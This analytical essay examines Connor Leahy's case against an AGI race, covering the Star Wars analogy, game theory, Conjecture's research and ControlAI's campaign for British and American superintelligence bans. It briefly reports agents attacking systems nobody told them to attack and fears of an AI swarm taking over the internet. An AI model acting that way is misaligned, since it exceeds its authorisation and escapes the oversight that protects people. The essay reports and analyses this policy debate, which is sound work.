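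Leahy was right that governments were joining the race to AGI. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire it. The Trump administration later put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan.

Leahy's strongest objection is that America would not control the AGI it built. Whether America or China wins the race matters only if the winner can control the result. He complains that Aschenbrenner skips this question and says in about one sentence that "we'll muddle through". In fact Aschenbrenner spends a whole chapter on alignment and proposes using AI systems to help people check other systems, and later to do the alignment research. Aschenbrenner calls the problem solvable but warns that things could easily go off the rails. Leahy may well find this plan inadequate, but he should have answered it.

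### The parallel with Star Wars

Leahy compares the entente strategy to the Strategic Defense Initiative, or Star Wars, Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. He says its supporters wanted to build the shield and then launch a nuclear attack on the Soviets. A coalition called "the détente" opposed them, and Carl Sagan decisively weakened their case by showing that nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter in which everyone loses.

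Much of this is wrong. Détente was the easing of relations with the Soviet Union in the 1970s, and it had ended before Reagan announced the plan in March 1983. The American nuclear stockpile shrank slightly under Reagan, though Leahy suggests it grew massively. Some strategists did think the United States could win a nuclear war. Colin Gray and Keith Payne argued in their 1980 article *Victory Is Possible* that attacks on Soviet weapons, combined with civil and missile defences, might hold American deaths to about 20 million. But Reagan himself made Leahy's point in almost the same words, saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

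Sagan and four colleagues published their nuclear winter paper in *Science* in December 1983. It alarmed the public, and other scientists soon disputed how severe the cooling would be, but the programme continued for another decade. Technical failure and the end of the Cold War did more than the paper to end it. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that scientists would need at least ten more years of research just to judge whether the programme's beam weapons could work.

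The comparison works better as a warning about provocation. Critics feared that a nearly finished shield would tempt the Soviets to strike, and the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov accused Reagan of trying to disarm his country. China might react the same way to an American project close to AGI. But the Soviets never struck, and the two countries later signed treaties reducing their arsenals, which supports Leahy's belief that rivals can agree to stop.

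Sagan's team could at least calculate how much sunlight a given amount of smoke would block. Nobody has a comparable model of AGI, and Leahy complains that there is no science of intelligence to build one on. So his claim that nobody can win an AGI race is much less certain than the claim about nuclear war.

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both cooperated. Leahy says the AGI race isn't like this, because if China races, everybody dies, and if America races too, everybody dies "marginally faster".

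Leahy's claim that racing gains nothing assumes that AGI built in a race has no chance of staying under control.

Now suppose *p* is 0.5 and a country that races has an even chance of winning. Give AGI under its own control a value of 1, AGI under a rival's control 0.6, and extinction 0. If the country races, it can expect 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.4. If it stays out, the rival builds AGI alone, and the result is worth 0.6 times the chance that the rival keeps control. For staying out to be worth 0.4 as well, that chance must rise from 0.5 to about 0.67. The same sum for other values of *p* gives:

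| Chance of control in a race (*p*) | Value of racing | Value of staying out if *p* doesn't change | Chance of control at which staying out is as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

With these values, staying out has to raise the chance of control by a third. When *p* is 0.05, that is less than two percentage points, which a rival might gain just by having more time. When *p* is 0.75, the rival would have to be certain of keeping control. Leahy's argument therefore depends on *p* being near zero. Amadori and colleagues, who include two of his co-authors on The Compendium, also say that believers in dominance and believers in extinction disagree about whether anyone can control a superintelligence.

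The table leaves out the possibility that neither country builds AGI. Suppose this is worth 0.7. If *p* is 0.5, building alone is worth only 0.5, so a country does better to hold back if its rival does, and to race if its rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and an agreement can hold as long as each side can check on the other. But a country building alone could take its time, and if that raised its chance of control above 0.7, it would do better to break the agreement. Its rival would then do better to stay out, because that would be worth more than 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, while racing would be worth 0.4. This game is called chicken, and in it each side wants to build while the other holds back. On these numbers Leahy is right that the race isn't a prisoner's dilemma, but a country can still gain by racing.

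People can oppose racing without sharing Leahy's near certainty of disaster. Dung and his co-author argue that advocates of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner would gain and neglect the alternatives. In 2025, they also doubted that a race to AGI was under way.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

The first large appeal from inside the companies was an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,100 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed it on 28 July 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. It has since reached 1,171 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wrote that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, the trap Leahy had described. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop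 the tools for slowing down, but did not yet ask it to slow anything.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

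He proposed putting independent evaluators inside the companies, coordinating among democracies, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. He also wrote that a pause on AI had made little sense in 2023, when Leahy signed the letter calling for one, because researchers couldn't learn much about alignment from such weak models.

Musk wrote "Dario is right" within an hour, and Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported him that day (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). President Trump warned that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026). On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, much the kind of self-regulation Leahy had said they wanted.

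On 30 November Amodei published an outline for binding law. The law would require risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one. It would also let the government block training or releases. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that on the same day Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass humans. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

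David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that big companies can afford and their smaller competitors can't. He was especially worried for companies that adapt small models for their own use. Amodei's plan is for frontier AI, so the strength of this objection depends on whether a law would cover those small models. In September Sacks had dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. Amodei says that Anthropic has since delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks.

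Leahy and Sacks want opposite policies, but both suspect the companies of seeking rules that suit themselves. Karpf similarly worries about letting the industry police itself, since Anthropic would help set the pace of a race it is winning. Still, Amodei's request for a government veto over his own products is hard to reconcile with Leahy's claim that no corporation wants real regulation. So far the request has put little burden on the companies. Eleven weeks after the September essay, Congress had passed no new law, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

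Amodei has done part of what Leahy asked. He has said publicly that his company can't solve the problem alone, asked the government for rules that bind every competitor, and called for talks with China. But he has not asked anyone to stop the race. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and writes that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. He still supports the entente strategy, though at a slower speed, while Leahy wants nobody to build AGI at any speed that companies would now accept.

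## From research at Conjecture to campaigning with ControlAI

Leahy was running an AI research company when he told Docker that no private company should build AGI. He doesn't describe a career change in the episode, and ControlAI comes up only as the workplace of the colleagues who wrote *A Narrow Path*. But he does explain why he thought politics had to come first.

Leahy thought a science of intelligence would take generations and AGI perhaps a couple of years, so the urgent task was to buy time. He also thought politicians were more open to persuasion than people assume. Some have considered and rejected the arguments, but he says most have never heard them. He described a politician who asked him questions for about an hour and was astonished to get answers from someone who wasn't selling anything.

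### What Conjecture tried

Leahy announced Conjecture in April 2022. He co-founded it with Sid Black, from EleutherAI, and Gabriel Alfour, who later worked with him on The Compendium. Unlike EleutherAI, Conjecture restricted what its researchers could publish, for fear of helping others build more powerful AI.

Adam Shimi, another of The Compendium's authors, ran an incubator at Conjecture called Refine, which looked for people with new ideas about alignment. Refine doesn't seem to have achieved its goals, according to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, an outside assessment from June 2023. In late 2022, Conjecture published a retrospective on its first eight months. A reader who admired the retrospective's candour agreed that nothing the company had done so far addressed the core difficulty of alignment.

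Conjecture later described "many months of dead ends". Its researchers had tried interpretability, or working out what the numbers inside a model do, and "cyborgism", or doing research in close partnership with language models. Since nobody knew how to align an AI, they chose the smaller goal of control, by which they meant building AI that has known limits and does exactly what people tell it.

In February 2023, they proposed doing this through cognitive emulation. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* contrasts it with the default path, in which a company trains one very capable model as the "brain", makes it as general as possible and lets it use tools freely. Conjecture wanted to train language models for specific, predictable tasks, use them sparingly and combine them with other components. A system for checking contracts, for example, might use one small model to find the clauses, ordinary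 code to compare them with a list, and another model to draft a note. If the note was wrong, someone could find which step failed.

The difficulty is that limiting each part of a system doesn't limit the whole, because parts can do things together that none can do alone. A reader of the forum post *Cognitive Emulation* understood this combined ability as the purpose of the design, with general intelligence emerging from the interaction of fairly small models. Cognitive emulation puts ordinary software around language models, which is how Leahy thought someone could turn GPT-4 into AGI. Its safety therefore depended on people being able to follow every step. I think it was a sensible research bet, but it needed some of the science that Leahy says nobody has.

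The June 2023 critics were much harsher. They advised alignment researchers not to join Conjecture, told the company to stop hiring junior staff, and questioned Leahy's character. One reader replied that such advice needed far stronger evidence and that some of the criticism was out of date. Another, who considered Leahy a colleague, found the attack on his character unconvincing but agreed that the research was thin, naming only a couple of posts as good and original enough. The second reply is more damaging because its writer had no wish to attack him.

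Conjecture still continued its research. Soon after the episode came out, it published a roadmap for what it called cognitive software, so Leahy hadn't given up on building things by the time of the interview.

### How independent was his money?

When Leahy claims to be financially independent, he leaves out Conjecture's investors. The company had raised about $10 million from venture capitalists by mid-2023. Its backers included Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe; the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross; Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX.

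Some of these names are awkward for a critic of FTX and the utopists. In June 2024, five months before the episode, Gross and Ilya Sutskever, one of the utopists, co-founded Safe Superintelligence to build the superintelligence that Leahy wants to prohibit.

This doesn't show that investors influenced what he said. He attacked FTX and Sutskever by name, and venture capitalists can't normally ask for their money back because a founder has criticised their friends. But a start-up may need to raise more money, and its investors want a return. His claim is too strong if it means that he had no financial ties to the people he was criticising, though it's fair if he only meant that nobody was stopping him from speaking.

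### Adviser, then director

Leahy's campaigning began well before he left Conjecture. In 2023, critics noted that he spent a lot of time talking to British policymakers. That November he attended the first AI Safety Summit, after warning that it might achieve little, and he worked with ControlAI to press governments for a pause on AGI.

Leahy was an adviser to ControlAI in those years. California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* names Andrea Miotti as ControlAI's founder and chief executive. Miotti previously ran policy at Conjecture, which may be why people sometimes treat the two organisations as one.

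In March 2026 Leahy announced in a post on his website, *Conjecture: A Retrospective*, that the company was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI as its US Director. His arguments from 2024 make the new job unsurprising, but they don't explain why the company closed, since he had held them for well over a year while still running it.

### A Narrow Path

ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024, a month before the episode. It divides the work into three phases.

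In the first, called Safety, countries would pass laws meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The laws would also prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems, systems that can break out of the environment they run in, and systems whose abilities nobody can bound in advance. Regulators would license large data centres and training runs.

In the second phase, Stability, an international treaty would create a tribunal, a joint research laboratory, and a body to set and check limits on computing power. The treaty is meant to keep the national bans from collapsing as soon as one country suspects another of cheating. In the third phase, Flourishing, researchers would develop a science of intelligence and use it to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

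So ControlAI, like Leahy, leaves open the possibility of building such systems one day. But without the missing science, a regulator who took the rule about abilities literally could refuse almost any new language model. And if the science takes generations, as Leahy believes it will, the 20-year ban would run out before researchers had finished.

### What he asks of listeners

Leahy warns listeners against responding to an enormous problem with great personal sacrifice. He says people who drop everything and make AI risk their identity mostly burn out, which helps nobody. He says most of the necessary work is boring because power is mostly boring, and describes the US government as long meetings, petty politics and writing things down.

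He mainly asks people to patiently explain the problem to those around them and to their politicians. He knows a man who emails his representatives a summary of the week's AI news and has got three meetings as a result. Leahy would like two people in every American state to do the same. If all hundred did as well, they would get 300 meetings, but he probably picked a success story, and politicians who agree to meet may still be far from voting the way he wants.

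Leahy also argues that emails could matter. Politicians have very little attention to spare, and those who keep raising a strange subject may lose their seats. Once many voters write about the subject, it stops being strange, and politicians can ask questions and look for allies. Leahy wants people from unions, churches and charities to take part, as well as the technology workers he assumes are listening.

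He suggests giving the problem 10% of one's attention, then lowers this to 5%, 1% and finally an hour or two a week. An hour or two is roughly 1% of a person's waking week, while 10% would be about 11 hours. For people who don't know where to begin, he recommends opening an empty document and writing down what they want the future to look like, what stands in the way and whom they could ask.

This is more practical than the ending of The Compendium, but it still depends on somebody having a law ready for the newly interested politician to support.

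### What ControlAI has achieved

ControlAI has tried Leahy's method on a larger scale. Its *Superintelligent AI* reports that since November 2024 ControlAI staff have briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, as well as the British prime minister's office. More than 100 British lawmakers had backed its campaign by December 2025, and Fortune (2026) put the number above 125 in July. The group also lists more than 30 Canadian lawmakers as supporters. It credits the British support partly to thousands of messages from the public. This gives some support to Leahy's advice, though ControlAI has an incentive to tell its supporters that their messages work.

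The British total includes members of both houses of Parliament and the devolved legislatures, about 7% of their combined membership. They signed a statement that asks for less than a ban. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and asks for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A lawmaker could agree with all of it and still want companies to build superintelligence under supervision.

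One supporter, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, went much further. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), he complained that his party had not yet introduced such regulation, despite promising it in its manifesto. He then proposed an amendment requiring an AI "kill switch", which could have put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. On 8 September 2026 he introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted it, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) confirms.

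Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support. They asked him to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a treaty (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). ControlAI published the letter.

These are real results for a small group, and ControlAI can fairly claim the draft bill as its own work. Other events are harder to credit to it. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, a peer called for a British ban and an international treaty, as ControlAI does, but described a lifelong interest in the subject (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

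The same caution applies to the American bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September. Leahy had been ControlAI's US Director for about six months by then, but that isn't evidence that he or the group caused the bill. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) connects the interest in both countries to fears of AI systems escaping human control, and the incidents of 2026 had given politicians plenty of reason to worry even without lobbying.

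### The two bills

The American bill would permanently ban superintelligence, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy such systems. Several people who work at AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

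ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind Sobel's bill, is more elaborate because it is meant to intervene before superintelligence exists. It covers three kinds of "precursor". The first is computing power, whose main suppliers would have to keep a register of their customers. The second is an AI's ability to do dangerous things largely by itself: hack, manipulate people, acquire money, and develop weapons or similar technology. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills. The third is automated AI research, which would be a crime in its own right.

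| | British bill (ControlAI's draft) | American bill |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Alex Sobel | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar |
| Superintelligence | AI able to damage national security seriously by defeating or evading the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police | AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment |
| Limits on other AI | Precautions against dangerous skills; ban on automated AI research | Pause on the most advanced systems, then federal approval |
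| Longest prison sentence | Life | 20 years |
| Main obstacle | The government opposes it | Republicans control Congress |

A company convicted under the British draft could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a court would normally order the model destroyed. Following a voluntary code of practice would be no defence to a charge of intentional development, which fits Leahy's contempt for self-regulation. The prohibition also binds the state, so the government couldn't build superintelligence itself.

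The ban on automated research applies only when an AI system shapes the aims or methods of the research and no person has approved them before each important stage. A company could still use AI to write code and run experiments, as long as its staff made the decisions rather than approving the AI's choices without scrutiny. But if its work noticeably improved a model's hacking ability, a court would presume that the company had run a substantial risk of helping to create superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that a reasonable developer would have acted differently.

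Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the traits that the American bill would ban. "Exceeds human cognitive ability" is a vague phrase, since computers have exceeded people at particular mental tasks for decades. ControlAI's definition is better on this point because it wouldn't cover a chatbot that is cleverer than its user but can't overpower the army. Its rules on precursors would still affect ordinary products, since a model that gets better at finding a bank's security flaws may also get better at breaking into banks.

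Neither bill is likely to pass soon. Cappelletti gives the American one "long odds". The British government told Parliament's campaigners that a ban was not the right approach, although Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that it was exploring narrower national security measures. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, normally the first full debate, for 13 November. Backbench bills very rarely become law, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, and MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue. Sobel argues that the bill will "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep".

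### Who would enforce a ban?

A country that bans superintelligence can't stop another from building it. ControlAI's draft doesn't criminalise work done wholly outside Britain, so a company could escape the law by moving its research abroad. The draft therefore obliges the government to seek a treaty and to hold an international meeting of ministers every six months. The treaty should include inspections, "a reasonable degree of assurance of compliance" and measures to induce other countries to join. The draft describes what enforcement should achieve but doesn't specify how to achieve it against a country with its own chips and a large army.

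*A Narrow Path* has a more concrete answer, which is to control computing power. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips, only a few companies can make them, and the data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips and check what they are used for, and treaty members could refuse to sell more to countries that didn't join. This seems workable as long as the major powers want an agreement. If China or the United States refused to join, the others would have to rely on trade pressure or threats, and a threat against a nuclear power isn't very credible.

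If Leahy is right about AI, the long-term problem is worse. He told Docker he was pretty sure there are undiscovered algorithms many times more efficient than today's, perhaps a million times, and that with a perfect one, human-level AI might run on a laptop. Limits on chips could still delay the first AGI, which he expects to be far less efficient than that, but each improvement in efficiency would weaken them. Governments would have to keep lowering the limits until they covered machines that ordinary people own, which are too numerous for inspectors to count.
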